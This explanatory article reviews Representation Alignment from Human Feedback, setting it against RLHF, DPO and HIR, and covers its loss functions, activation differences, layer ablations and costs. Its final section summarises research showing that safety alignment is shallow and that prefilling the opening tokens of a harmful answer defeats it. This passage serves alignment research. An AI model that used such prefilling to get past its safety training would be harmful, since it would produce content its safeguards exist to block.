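# Representation alignment from human feedback: training language models on the activation difference between preferred and dispreferred instructions

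## Background: preference data, hidden states and the idea behind RAHF

Representation Alignment from Human Feedback (RAHF) is a method for training a language model to give the kind of answers people prefer. Most such methods work on the model's output, either by making preferred answers more probable or by training the model to earn a high score from a second network that predicts human judgments. RAHF instead works on the numbers the model computes internally. It measures how these numbers differ when the model processes the same answer once after a description of a good assistant and once after a description of a bad one. It then trains the model to shift the numbers in the direction from the bad case to the good one.

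*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAHF in December 2023. All ten authors worked at Fudan University in Shanghai. A revised version with the same title (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) appeared in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Bangkok. The first version's experiments used LLaMA2-7B, from Meta, and the revision added Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral AI. Both models have about 7 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network. Neither version includes a larger model, so the results don't show how the method behaves at greater scale.

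### Preference pairs and the usual ways of using them

RAHF uses preference pairs, each consisting of one query and two responses, one labelled preferred and the other dispreferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that data is collected in this form because comparisons are often easier to get from people than expert demonstrations.

Liu and colleagues showed volunteers comparisons of this kind when evaluating RAHF. In one, someone writes that they have been working out and eating better but have lost only three pounds. Response A suggests that they may not be eating enough or exercising enough. Response B blames "not eating enough calories to create a calorie deficit", which has the arithmetic backwards, and then recommends a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day. The volunteer picks A, B or "similar". Neither answer is very good, and sensible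 people could disagree about which is better. In a training set, a choice like this becomes a label that counts as much as any other.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to use preference data. It takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on example answers, raising the probability of each successive word in them. With preference pairs, SFT uses only the preferred responses and discards the others. The model gets no information about what made the discarded response worse, and when both responses are bad, it learns to imitate the less bad one.

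Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses both halves of the pair. In the standard recipe, described by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations for SFT and then ranked model outputs. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a single number. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two rewards determines how often people would choose one response over the other. A gap of 0 means that they would choose either response half the time, and a gap of 1 means that they would choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. The researchers then trained the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Generating text involves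 discrete choices, so ordinary gradient training does not apply directly, and researchers usually use a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead. The full combination is called RLHF-PPO. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known formula for the best possible model under a given reward and drift penalty, which multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Solving the formula for the reward gives the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for the response to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the query. Both responses in a pair share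 the query, so that term cancels when their rewards are subtracted.

The DPO loss measures how much the log-probability of the preferred response has risen relative to the reference model, then subtracts the same quantity for the dispreferred response. It multiplies the difference by a constant that represents the strength of the drift penalty and converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The further this probability falls below 1, the larger the loss. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round get more weight, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the reference model in the loss implicitly preserves the drift penalty.

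### What Liu and colleagues held against these methods

Liu and colleagues begin their case for RAHF by criticizing both routes. They object to RLHF's complexity, its instability, its sensitivity to hyperparameters (the settings a researcher fixes before training), and the resources needed to train a reward model and a value network, which estimates how much reward to expect. Little of this is controversial. Rafailov and colleagues also call RLHF complex and often unstable, though they too were proposing a replacement. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a poor reward model can badly distort everything trained on it.

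Liu and colleagues object more specifically to methods without a reward model. DPO and its relatives train the language model directly on the labelled responses, so wrong labels and poor texts affect it directly. Liu and colleagues point to dull or very short responses that recur in preference data and may bias the model. They don't think deleting these responses solves the problem, because that also removes the information their labels gave about human preferences. In RLHF, they argue, the reward model shields the language model from this noise. They also consider it an open question whether reward-free training generalises well to queries unlike those in the training set. RLHF has an advantage here because a reward model can score answers to unlabelled queries. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts without human labels.

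The shielding argument is the weaker of the two, because the reward model trains on the same noisy labels and the language model is then optimised towards its mistakes. A reward model may average out scattered errors, but it has no obvious way to correct consistent ones, such as those from labellers who reliably favour a certain style. Liu and colleagues nevertheless wanted a method with RLHF's supposed resistance to noise but without its complexity, and they looked for it in the model's internal activity.

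### Hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a new one. The vector a layer outputs for a token is that token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B a hidden state has 4,096 entries, and an answer of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states, one per token at each layer. The model predicts the next token from the output of the final layer.

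In models of this type, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. So if the same answer follows two different instructions, the hidden states of the answer's tokens will differ between the two runs, and that difference must come from the instructions.

Liu and colleagues say they record both sides of the comparison over a single response because comparing two different answers position by position would not work nearly as well. The twelfth token might be "calories" in one answer and "the" in the other, so subtracting their hidden states would mostly measure the difference between those two words.

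### From reading activations to controlling behaviour

The idea that such a difference can be useful comes from representation engineering, which Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed in *Representation Engineering* (2023), two months before RAHF. Much of the earlier work tried to explain a network neuron by neuron, or through small circuits of connected neurons. Zou and colleagues instead studied patterns of activity across whole layers. They separated reading, which means finding the pattern that goes with a concept such as honesty, from control, which means changing that pattern and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

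They treated control as the stricter test because a pattern that accompanies honest answers may be a by-product. If adding the pattern to the hidden states makes answers more honest, the pattern has some causal role.

One of Zou and colleagues' tools for controlling a model is the contrast vector. The researcher runs the same input through the model under two contrasting prompts, subtracts one set of hidden states from the other, and adds the scaled difference to the model's hidden states as it runs. This worked much better than using a single fixed direction for each concept, which pushes the hidden states the same way whatever the input. However, every new input needs extra runs to compute the vector. To avoid these runs, they also trained a small weight update to reproduce the shift, a technique they named Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA). RAHF's last step builds on LoRRA.

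### Changing a model with few numbers: LoRA

The small weight update is an instance of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. Most of a language model consists of large weight matrices, each of which multiplies an incoming vector x to give an output vector h. LoRA leaves the original matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

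h = W₀x + BAx

A compresses x to a few numbers, and B expands them back to full size. The rank is how many numbers A produces. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a dimension of 4,096 and a rank of 8, which also fit RAHF. The full matrix then holds 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million. A and B together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, which is 1/256 as many. However, the update can only move the matrix's output along eight directions. Hu and colleagues expected that fine-tuning would rarely need more, and practice has largely supported them. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) call LoRA the de facto standard for fine-tuning with few parameters in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*.

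In RAHF, as in LoRA, B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. After training, adding BA to W₀ permanently lets the model run as fast as the original. LoRA's scaling constant, also called alpha, is unrelated to the α in RAHF.

### The RAHF pipeline

RAHF has three steps. First, it fine-tunes on preference pairs, either training one model to respond differently to a "good assistant" and a "bad assistant" instruction (RAHF-SCIT) or training two models, one on preferred and one on dispreferred responses (RAHF-Dual). Second, it processes the same query and response once with the preferred instruction and once with the dispreferred one, then subtracts the hidden states to get a difference vector for each response token at each chosen layer. Third, it returns to the base model and trains only the LoRA matrices A and B, until the model's hidden states are close to their original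 values plus α times the difference vector, where α is the intervention strength. None of the steps uses a reward model or reinforcement learning.

Zou and colleagues had no equivalent of step one because they mostly worked with concepts their models had already learned, often in chat models that had gone through alignment training. Liu and colleagues argue that a model with only basic fine-tuning must be taught explicitly what people prefer before the two prompts will produce clearly different activity.

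The two instructions are the same for every query. The preferred one opens "You are a good, respectful and honest assistant", and the dispreferred one opens "You are a bad, disrespectful and dishonest assistant". Each then lists fourteen qualities that are rough opposites of those in the other, such as helpful and useless, harmless and harmful, interesting and boring, or specific and vague. For a question that makes no sense, the preferred instruction asks for an explanation of the problem, while the dispreferred one asks the model to "still answer the question and share false information when necessary". Liu and colleagues wanted the contrast to cover a wide range of human preferences at once, from safety to liveliness, whereas Zou and colleagues typically extracted one concept at a time.

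Any protection against noisy labels would have to come after the first step of the pipeline. That step trains directly on the labelled pairs, including the dull and mislabelled ones, so the models that supply the difference vectors are as exposed to labelling errors as a DPO model would be. The final model trains on differences between hidden states and never directly on the probability of a labelled response. This may filter out some of the errors, since an occasional wrong label need not have much effect on the difference between two instructions. Or the errors may still reach the final model through those differences. Testing this would require training sets with a known share of flipped labels.

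## Teaching the preference: one model or two

The difference vectors can only capture what a model already does differently under the two instructions, so the rest of the pipeline depends on how well the first step teaches the model to distinguish them. Liu and colleagues added this step because they argued that a model without alignment training does not correctly understand what people prefer, unlike the chat models Zou and colleagues studied.

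The argument is doubtful when put that strongly. A model trained on a large body of text has read plenty about honesty, rudeness and danger, and can probably tell a good assistant from a bad one in the abstract. Two narrower claims are easier to defend. A paragraph about good assistants may not much affect the answers of a model with little practice at following instructions. And a list of fourteen adjectives doesn't show how people trade those qualities off, for instance whether they prefer a blunt correct answer to a pleasant vague one, while preference pairs do contain that information. Liu and colleagues also ran the pipeline without this step, and that ablation is the most direct test of their argument.

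The base model's earlier training also matters. In the first version of the paper, the base model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instruction-following examples from Stanford. For the ACL version, Liu and colleagues switched to Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and updated every weight over three epochs (full passes through the data). The model that was meant to learn human preferences from scratch had therefore already been trained on many conversations from a dataset about being helpful and harmless.

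### Hindsight Instruction Relabeling

RAHF-SCIT, the one-model variant, adapts Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR). *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced HIR so that models could learn from failures as well as successes. When a model is asked for the correct answer and gives a wrong one, a method that imitates only good answers discards it. HIR keeps the wrong answer as a training example but changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", to which it is a good response. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent that missed its goal can still learn from the attempt if the researcher treats the outcome it reached as the goal.

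HIR alternates between two phases. In the sampling phase, the model answers training questions with enough randomness that its answers vary. A script then compares each final answer with the known one and attaches the instruction for a correct or a wrong answer, depending on the result. In the training phase, the model learns from these relabelled examples for ten epochs before sampling again. Zhang and colleagues also cut answers off at random points and trained the model to complete them under an instruction that matched the original result.

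The HIR loss has three terms. The supervised term raises the probability of each answer under its new instruction. The entropy term, with a weight of 0.001, keeps the sampled answers varied. The contrastive term, with a weight of 1, compares an answer's probability under every question-and-instruction combination in the batch and trains the model to make the answer most probable under its own combination. Zhang and colleagues added this term so that the model would not learn to give the same output regardless of the instruction.

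HIR was tested with FLAN-T5-large, a Google model, on 12 reasoning tasks from the BigBench collection, such as working out who holds which ball after a series of swaps. Its reported average was about 68%, against 56% for a method that imitates only the correct samples and 35% for PPO. Ordinary fine-tuning, which had the advantage of seeing the right answers, reached 64%.

These results support RAHF less than they might seem to. The feedback came from a script that checked answers, not from human preferences. Zhang and colleagues also tested several parts of the method by removing them one at a time, but they did not remove the contrastive term, the part RAHF-SCIT relies on most.

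Preference labels also differ from right-and-wrong labels because a dispreferred response is only worse than its partner, not necessarily bad in itself. Liu and colleagues showed their volunteers two middling answers about losing weight. Had that comparison been a training pair, the losing answer would have been presented as the work of a "bad, disrespectful and dishonest assistant", though it was at most slightly worse. For cases with a learned reward model, Zhang and colleagues had suggested a finer scale, with instructions such as "give me an answer that ranks about 75% in training data", but Liu and colleagues used only the two extremes.

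### RAHF-SCIT: one model, two instructions

Liu and colleagues dropped HIR's sampling phase and trained on a fixed set of preference pairs. Each pair supplies two examples. One joins the preferred instruction, the query and the preferred response, and the other joins the dispreferred instruction, the same query and the dispreferred response. For each example with instruction p, query q and response r, equation 1 of their paper gives the loss:

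L = −Σ [ P⁺ + log( exp(P⁺) / (exp(P⁺) + exp(P⁻)) ) ]

P⁺ is log π(r | p, q), the log-probability the model gives the response under its matching instruction p. P⁻ is log π(r | p\*, q), the log-probability of the same response under the opposite instruction p\*. The plus sign marks the matching instruction, which isn't always the preferred one. For a dispreferred response, P⁺ is the log-probability under the dispreferred instruction.

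The supervised term, P⁺, is by itself ordinary fine-tuning with the instruction placed in front. The logarithm that follows is the contrast term. The fraction inside it, called the contrast share, lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the response becomes more probable under its own instruction than under the opposite one. Equation 1 holds the query fixed and changes only the instruction, whereas HIR compared an answer with every question and instruction in the batch. A model can therefore do well on the contrast term only by responding to the instruction, while it can do well on HIR's term partly by matching answers to questions.

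Suppose a preferred response has 40 tokens, and the model assigns it a log-probability of −40 under the preferred instruction, an average of −1 per token, and −42 under the dispreferred one. The contrast share is then 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. The contrast term adds the negative logarithm of that share, 0.127, and the supervised term adds 40, for a total of 40.127.

The sizes of the two terms exaggerate the imbalance, because training responds to how fast a loss changes and not to how large it is. Raising P⁺ by a small amount always lowers the supervised term by the same amount, a pull of 1. The pull of the contrast term equals 1 minus the contrast share, and it acts on both numbers, raising P⁺ and lowering P⁻. In the example it is 0.119, so the supervised term still pulls about eight times as hard. How this changes with the gap between the two log-probabilities is easy to work out:

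| Gap, P⁺ − P⁻ | Contrast share | Contrast term | Pull of the contrast term |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The contrast term has almost no effect once the gap reaches 5. In a 40-token response, a gap of 5 means each token is on average only about 13% more probable under the right instruction, and in a 200-token response, about 2.5%. DPO, as Liu and colleagues ran it, multiplies its own gap by 0.1 before converting it to a probability, so it continues to affect training until that gap is roughly ten times as large. The comparison is loose because DPO's gap is between two responses. The model can therefore nearly satisfy SCIT's contrast term while behaving only a little differently under the two instructions. This assumes that P⁺ and P⁻ cover the whole response, as in equation 1. Training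 code often averages over tokens instead, which would turn −40 and −42 into −1 and −1.05, with a share of only 0.512, and the contrast term would continue to affect training for much longer.

Liu and colleagues say the aim is to make preferred responses more probable and dispreferred ones less probable under the preferred instruction, and the reverse under the dispreferred instruction. Under the preferred instruction, these two changes come from separate examples. The preferred response's example makes that response more probable. The dispreferred response becomes less probable only through its own example, where p\* is the preferred instruction.

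### The same loss as a classifier

The contrast share has a simple interpretation. Imagine that someone tosses a fair coin to choose one of the two instructions, the model writes a response to the query under that instruction, and an observer sees only the query and the response. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the instruction was p is

P(p | q, r) = π(r | p, q) · ½ / ( π(r | p, q) · ½ + π(r | p\*, q) · ½ )

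The halves cancel, which leaves exactly the contrast share. Equal odds are the right assumption because every preference pair supplies one example with each instruction. In the example, the observer would be 88% sure that the response came from the preferred instruction. Minimising the contrast term therefore trains the model to classify which instruction a response goes with. Since the instruction stands for the human label, this also trains the model to classify responses as preferred or dispreferred.

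This makes SCIT less reward-free than Liu and colleagues suggest. Subtracting a response's log-probability under the dispreferred instruction from its log-probability under the preferred one gives a score for how much the response resembles the preferred examples. In the worked example the score is 2, which means odds of about 7 to 1 in favor of the preferred instruction. Liu and colleagues never use the score, but a model that can produce it does much of what a reward model does. The reward model in RLHF, though, learns from comparisons and only has to rank the better response above the worse one, while SCIT judges each response alone. If both responses to a query are good, the reward model can still rank them, but SCIT's classifier has to learn that one of them came from the bad assistant.

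The interpretation also explains why this training should help the next step. A model's final hidden states determine its next-token probabilities, so to give the same response different probabilities under the two instructions, the model must produce different hidden states for it, at least at the last layer and in practice earlier too. The contrast term therefore trains the model to produce the kind of difference that RAHF then records.

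However, the contrast term has the largest gradient on examples where the model currently gets the instruction wrong, and these will include mislabelled examples once the model has learnt something about preferences. DPO's loss has the same weakness.

### Did the loss include the supervised term?

Equation 1 contains the supervised term, but this conflicts with the appendix. In the appendix of both versions of the paper, Liu and colleagues write that for RAHF-SCIT they used HIR's hyperparameters "but omitted the supervised training loss".

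The appendix is probably closer to what Liu and colleagues ran. It names one specific departure from HIR, which is unlikely to be a mistake, and they call the resulting model "discriminative" when they describe how they use it. Equation 1 is also a simplification. It omits the entropy and drift-penalty terms that SCIT took over from HIR, each with a coefficient of 0.001, and the label smoothing of 0.2, which spreads part of the training target over tokens other than the correct one. This evidence isn't proof, so anyone repeating the experiment should take the loss from the released training script instead of equation 1.

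Without the supervised term, the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities. Values of −400 and −402 give the same loss as −40 and −42, so the model can lose its ability to write sensible text without raising the loss, as long as it still tells the instructions apart. This would be a serious problem for a model that answers users, but it may do little harm here because the SCIT model only supplies hidden states. However, the final step shifts the base model's hidden states by the differences found in the SCIT model, and the further the SCIT model drifts from the base, the less reason there is to expect those differences to mean the same thing in both models.

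Whether SCIT's first step kept the supervised term also affects the comparison with HIR, a baseline that Liu and colleagues trained with the same settings. If it did, the first-step model is nearly the same as the HIR model, and any gain of RAHF-SCIT over HIR comes from the later steps. If it did not, the comparison mixes the effect of changing the first step with the effect of the later steps.

### RAHF-Dual: two models, no instructions

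The two-model variant avoids contrastive losses altogether. Liu and colleagues split the preference data into D_h, which holds the queries with their preferred responses, and D_l, which holds the same queries with their dispreferred responses. They then fine-tuned one model on each half. Equations 2 and 3 are standard supervised fine-tuning, written twice:

π_h = argmax over θ of Σ log π(r | q; θ), summed over (q, r) in D_h

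π_l = argmax over θ of Σ log π(r | q; θ), summed over (q, r) in D_l

Here θ is the model's weights, and "argmax" means the weights that make the sum as large as possible. Neither equation contains an instruction, so each model learns its side of the preference from the responses alone. Liu and colleagues first give it the preferred or dispreferred instruction when they record its hidden states.

Liu and colleagues trained the preferred model with the same settings as their Preferred-SFT baseline, two epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the two should be more or less the same model. They also used it as the reference model for DPO.

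The paper calls the two models "a good guy and a bad guy", but "bad guy" overstates what D_l can teach. The dispreferred model imitates responses that lost a comparison, and many of those may be decent. It is a somewhat worse assistant, and this training would make it malicious only if the losing responses were malicious. Equations 2 and 3 also contain nothing that pushes the two models apart. Both start from the same base and see the same queries, so if the preferred and dispreferred responses are broadly similar, the models will be too. SCIT at least has a term that penalises the model for treating the two cases alike.

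Dual's simplicity also has advantages. Both models stay ordinary language models that can write fluent answers, which SCIT cannot guarantee without a supervised term. Both models also learn about equally whatever the two halves of the data share, such as the general style of a chat answer, so it should largely cancel when RAHF subtracts one model's hidden states from the other's. And Dual gives no extra weight to pairs the models currently rank wrongly, so an occasional flipped label adds one misplaced response to each model's training data and does limited damage.

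### What the first step costs

Liu and colleagues call RAHF "computationally efficient" in their abstract. They list their hyperparameters but give no GPU hours or memory use, so the claim has to be tested by counting the computation. A convenient unit is one learning pass, in which a model processes one response once and the training algorithm computes how each trainable weight should change.

Under the ACL settings, the first step of RAHF-Dual takes four learning passes per preference pair, because each of the two models goes through its own response twice. RAHF-SCIT takes eight, because it processes both responses under both instructions to get P⁺ and P⁻, and does this for two epochs. Each of these passes also includes an instruction of about 60 words. DPO, as Liu and colleagues ran it, also takes eight, with two to train the reference model and six for three epochs over both responses.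 The reference model must also process both responses at least once without learning.

| Method | Models trained on the pairs | Learning passes per pair | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF-SCIT | one, all weights | 8 | LoRA training on 8,000 examples |
| RAHF-Dual | two, all weights | 4 | LoRA training on 20,000 short examples |
| DPO | one with all weights (the reference), then a LoRA | 2 + 6 | nothing |
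| RLHF-PPO | a reward model, all weights | 6 | PPO on a 7B model, with text generation |

The RAHF figures in the last column are based on 500 batches of 16 for SCIT and 2,500 batches of 8 for Dual, which uses only the first 64 tokens of each response. Each example takes one learning pass and three passes without learning, one for each instruction and one through the unmodified base model. If the preference data has many thousands of pairs, this last stage adds little, and Dual takes somewhat less computation than DPO while SCIT takes about the same. If the dataset is small, Dual's 20,000 examples can take more computation than the whole first step. DPO could also have used less computation than it did here. Its reference model doesn't have to be freshly trained, and using the base model instead reduces the computation to six passes per pair.

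RAHF compares less well with DPO on memory. When every weight is trainable, the usual optimiser keeps four numbers per weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. For 7 billion weights at two bytes per number, these alone take 56 GB. DPO with LoRA trains only a small number of weights, so its two full copies of the model, one to train and one for reference, take about 28 GB. ModelScope's *LLM Human Alignment Training Documentation* warns users of its training library about the second copy and recommends at least two cards if each has 24 GB or less. The second copy is avoidable, though, because the reference model is the trained model with its LoRA switched off. RAHF's final stage needs three full models for Dual (the base, the preferred and the dispreferred) and two for SCIT, unless the hidden states are recorded beforehand. In these experiments DPO's reference model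 also needed full fine-tuning, so peak memory is similar for both methods. Starting from an existing fine-tuned model would avoid that peak for DPO but not for RAHF.

The first version of the paper shows that the claims about computing requirements have little support. In it, Liu and colleagues trained the two Dual models with LoRA at rank 16 for three epochs, while SCIT used the same full fine-tuning as HIR. Dual's first step therefore needed less memory and fewer learning passes per pair, six against SCIT's eight. Liu and colleagues nevertheless described SCIT as having lower hardware requirements, "especially in terms of GPU utilization". They may have been thinking of the later stages, where Dual has to run two models to collect hidden states.

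The efficiency claim is better supported against RLHF-PPO. PPO has to generate responses token by token during training, and its standard set-up uses four networks: the model in training, a frozen copy for the drift penalty, the reward model and a value network. RAHF generates no text at any stage. However, DPO and HIR had already avoided reinforcement learning, and RAHF is at most slightly more efficient than those two methods.

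The way Liu and colleagues split their data also affected what each method trained on. In the first version of the paper, they gave DPO, HIR and the other reward-free baselines the entire training set and split it only for RLHF-PPO, between the reward model and the PPO stage. For the ACL version, they used UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs, and split the training data for every method. They used the first part for RAHF's first step, the reward model and all other baselines, and the second part to construct RAHF's final model and run PPO. RAHF and RLHF-PPO therefore trained on text that DPO and Preferred-SFT did not. Although RAHF's last step doesn't use the preference labels on that text, a DPO model trained on both parts might have scored higher.

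## Recording the activation difference

RAHF's second step runs existing text through the model or models from the first step and saves some of their hidden states, without any training. Liu and colleagues define the step in equations 4 and 5 of the ACL version. The step reduces to one subtraction, but readers can easily mistake which two things RAHF subtracts.

### Lining up the two runs

For example, RAHF makes two inputs from the question by the person who has lost only three pounds and the answer that begins "It is possible that you are not seeing any weight loss". One input starts with the preferred instruction and the other with the dispreferred instruction. At this stage the model only processes the finished answer, once in each input, and doesn't generate any text.

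The preferred instruction has 59 words and the dispreferred one has 52. If every word were one token, the answer would start seven positions later in the preferred input, and the position that holds "possible" there would hold "weight" in the dispreferred input. Subtracting at that position would compare two different words, which using a single response is meant to avoid. RAHF therefore pads the shorter input with filler tokens until each response token sits at the same position in both. Software normally pairs padding with a mask that keeps the filler from affecting other tokens.

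At each chosen layer, RAHF then computes

v(l, t) = h(l, t | p⁺, q, r) − h(l, t | p⁻, q, r)

Here h(l, t | p⁺, q, r) is the hidden state at layer l for token t of the response r, when the preferred instruction p⁺ and the query q come before the response. The other term is the same except that the dispreferred instruction p⁻ replaces p⁺. The difference vector v is computed only for the tokens of the response.

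Three entries, instead of the real 4,096, are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the hidden state for "weight" at layer 14 is (0.9, −0.2, 1.1) under the preferred instruction and (0.4, 0.1, 1.1) under the dispreferred one:

(0.9, −0.2, 1.1) − (0.4, 0.1, 1.1) = (0.5, −0.3, 0)

The preferred instruction raises the first entry by 0.5, lowers the second by 0.3 and has no effect on the third.

The activation difference compares two hidden states for the same word of the same answer, one computed with the preferred instruction and the other with the dispreferred instruction. Only the instruction paragraph at the start of the input changes, so "preferred" and "dispreferred" describe the instructions, not the answer. RAHF would process an excellent answer and a terrible one in the same way, without using the answer's preference label. What the difference contains is harder to determine and depends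 on how the model uses the instruction.

### One vector per token

RAHF computes a separate difference vector for each token of each response, as Zou and colleagues do with their contrast vectors. Researchers often instead average such differences over a whole dataset to get a steering vector, which is one fixed direction per layer.

Averaging the difference vectors over tokens can lose a lot of information. Suppose the next token in the weight-loss answer has the difference vector (−0.1, 0.3, 0.2). The average over the two tokens is then (0.2, 0, 0.1). The second entry is zero even though the instruction clearly affected it at both tokens, because the two effects had opposite signs.

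Because RAHF keeps every vector, it also keeps noise specific to one word or answer, which averaging over thousands of answers would remove. Any smoothing has to happen in the last step, when one small weight update must fit all the vectors at once.

The vectors also take up space, with about 1.3 million numbers per example (five layers × 64 tokens × 4,096 entries). At two bytes per number, Dual's 20,000 training examples would need about 52 GB. SCIT trains on 8,000 examples but records up to 512 tokens of each response, so it could need as much as 168 GB. Avoiding this storage requires keeping the first-step models in memory.

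### Two models in one subtraction

RAHF-SCIT passes both inputs through the same model, so only the instruction can cause a difference in activations. RAHF-Dual passes the input with the preferred instruction through the preferred model and the input with the dispreferred instruction through the dispreferred model, so both the instruction and the weights change between the runs.

Adding and subtracting the same quantity, the preferred model's hidden state under the dispreferred instruction, separates the two causes. Write P for the preferred model's hidden state and D for the dispreferred model's:

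v = [ P(p⁺) − P(p⁻) ] + [ P(p⁻) − D(p⁻) ]

The left bracket is the instruction effect, the change in one model's activations when the instruction changes. The right bracket is the model effect, the difference between two models' activations on the same input. In the three-number example, if P(p⁻) were (0.7, 0, 1.1), the instruction effect would be (0.2, −0.2, 0) and the model effect would be (0.3, −0.1, 0). The model effect would remain even if the two instructions were identical.

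Liu and colleagues point out that two separately trained models may not share a feature space, which is a weakness of this method. Ordinary training doesn't fix which entries of a hidden state represent which features. One model might represent politeness as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), with each model's later layers using its own arrangement correctly. Subtracting them gives (1, −1), a large difference even though the models agree completely.

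It is unclear how much this matters for Dual. Subtracting the hidden states of two models that started from different random weights would be close to meaningless, because the models would have little in common. Dual's two models start from the same base model and train only briefly, so their hidden states probably keep most of the base model's arrangement. However, nothing in Dual's training keeps the models close to the base. SCIT has a small drift penalty, which Liu and colleagues say makes the recorded hidden states more stable to use on the original model.

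Running both Dual models under the same instruction would measure the model effect directly. Removing that effect would be a mistake, however. The models were trained without either instruction, so what they learnt from the preferred and dispreferred responses shows up largely in the difference between them. The model effect therefore mixes the preference signal with any mismatch caused by training the models separately.

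### Which layers to record

Liu and colleagues record the activation difference at every second layer from 10 to 20 of the model's 32, which they write as (10, 20, 2). That is five layers if the range excludes 20, as it would in Python, and six if it includes 20. They say they followed Zou and colleagues' settings, which makes it less likely that they picked the range because it scored well on their own tests.

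Liu and colleagues reason that the earliest layers can't yet represent the whole input, while those near the top are more specific to the task. Zou and colleagues had found middle layers best for capturing concepts. To check, Liu and colleagues moved the range of layers and scored the final models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that measures how often a language model judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

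| Layers | RAHF-Dual, % of wins | RAHF-SCIT, % of wins |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 12, 2), early | 58.32 | 62.40 |
| (10, 20, 2), middle | 86.98 | 87.44 |
| (20, 30, 2), late | 26.93 | 76.25 |

The middle layers are clearly best for both variants. With the early layers, Dual drops 29 points and SCIT drops 25, although the early range shares at least layer 10 with the middle one. With the late layers, SCIT drops only 11 points, but Dual drops 60 and loses almost three in four comparisons.

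Liu and colleagues give two reasons for Dual's collapse. Activation differences grow with depth, so the same intervention strength (α) changes the late layers more and damages the model's ability to write. Dual also takes its two hidden states from different models, which represent the same text differently. The growth with depth should affect SCIT too, but SCIT still performs fairly well, so most of Dual's extra drop in performance seems to come from using two models. This is some evidence that the mismatch between their representations is a real problem, at least near the top of the network.

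In the ablation, the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B gave the best AlpacaEval score at the α used. This doesn't show that preferences are located in those layers. Because α stayed the same, the layer ranges differed in the size of the shift as well as in their place in the network. The late layers might do much better with a smaller α, or with a shift scaled to the size of the hidden states at each layer.

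### Why Dual stops after 64 tokens

SCIT records up to 512 response tokens, but Dual records only the first 64, about 50 English words. Liu and colleagues say that the instruction has less influence on later parts of the response and that using those parts lowered performance, but their appendix gives no figures for the drop. The appendix to the first version of the paper does not mention a 64-token limit. The limit may be related to the switch from LoRA to full fine-tuning in Dual's first step, which lets the two models move further apart.

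The fading is unsurprising, because as the answer goes on, more of the text before each token is the answer itself, which is identical in both runs. After 60 words of polite advice about diet and exercise, the next word is fairly predictable whether the input began by describing a good assistant or a bad one. Using the same response in both runs makes the subtraction meaningful, but it also makes the two sets of activations more alike as the response gets longer.

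This may hurt Dual and not SCIT because only Dual's difference vectors include a model effect. When the instruction effect fades in SCIT, the difference vector shrinks towards zero, and a training target with almost no shift is harmless. In Dual the model effect remains, because two sets of weights can produce different hidden states even where they predict the same next word. Late in a response, Dual's vectors may therefore consist mostly of the model effect. Plotting the size of both effects by token position would test this conjecture.

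### How far into a response alignment training reaches

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) found a similar fading when they compared models before and after alignment training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, they had an aligned model answer 1,000 queries and checked where each of its tokens ranked in the untuned model's predictions. For Llama-2 and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens were also the untuned model's top prediction, and 92.2% were in its top three. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "However" or "Thank". The two models differed most at the start of an answer, and soon after the fifth token the aligned model's token was on average among the untuned model's top five.

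The pattern is starker for safety. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) generated harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and measured how much aligned and unaligned models differed in their predictions for each next token. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. The aligned models had mainly learnt to start with a refusal.

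Two further tests by Qi and colleagues support that interpretation. When they forced the unaligned Llama-2-7B to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any training. They also gave aligned models the opening tokens of a harmful answer to continue, and the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

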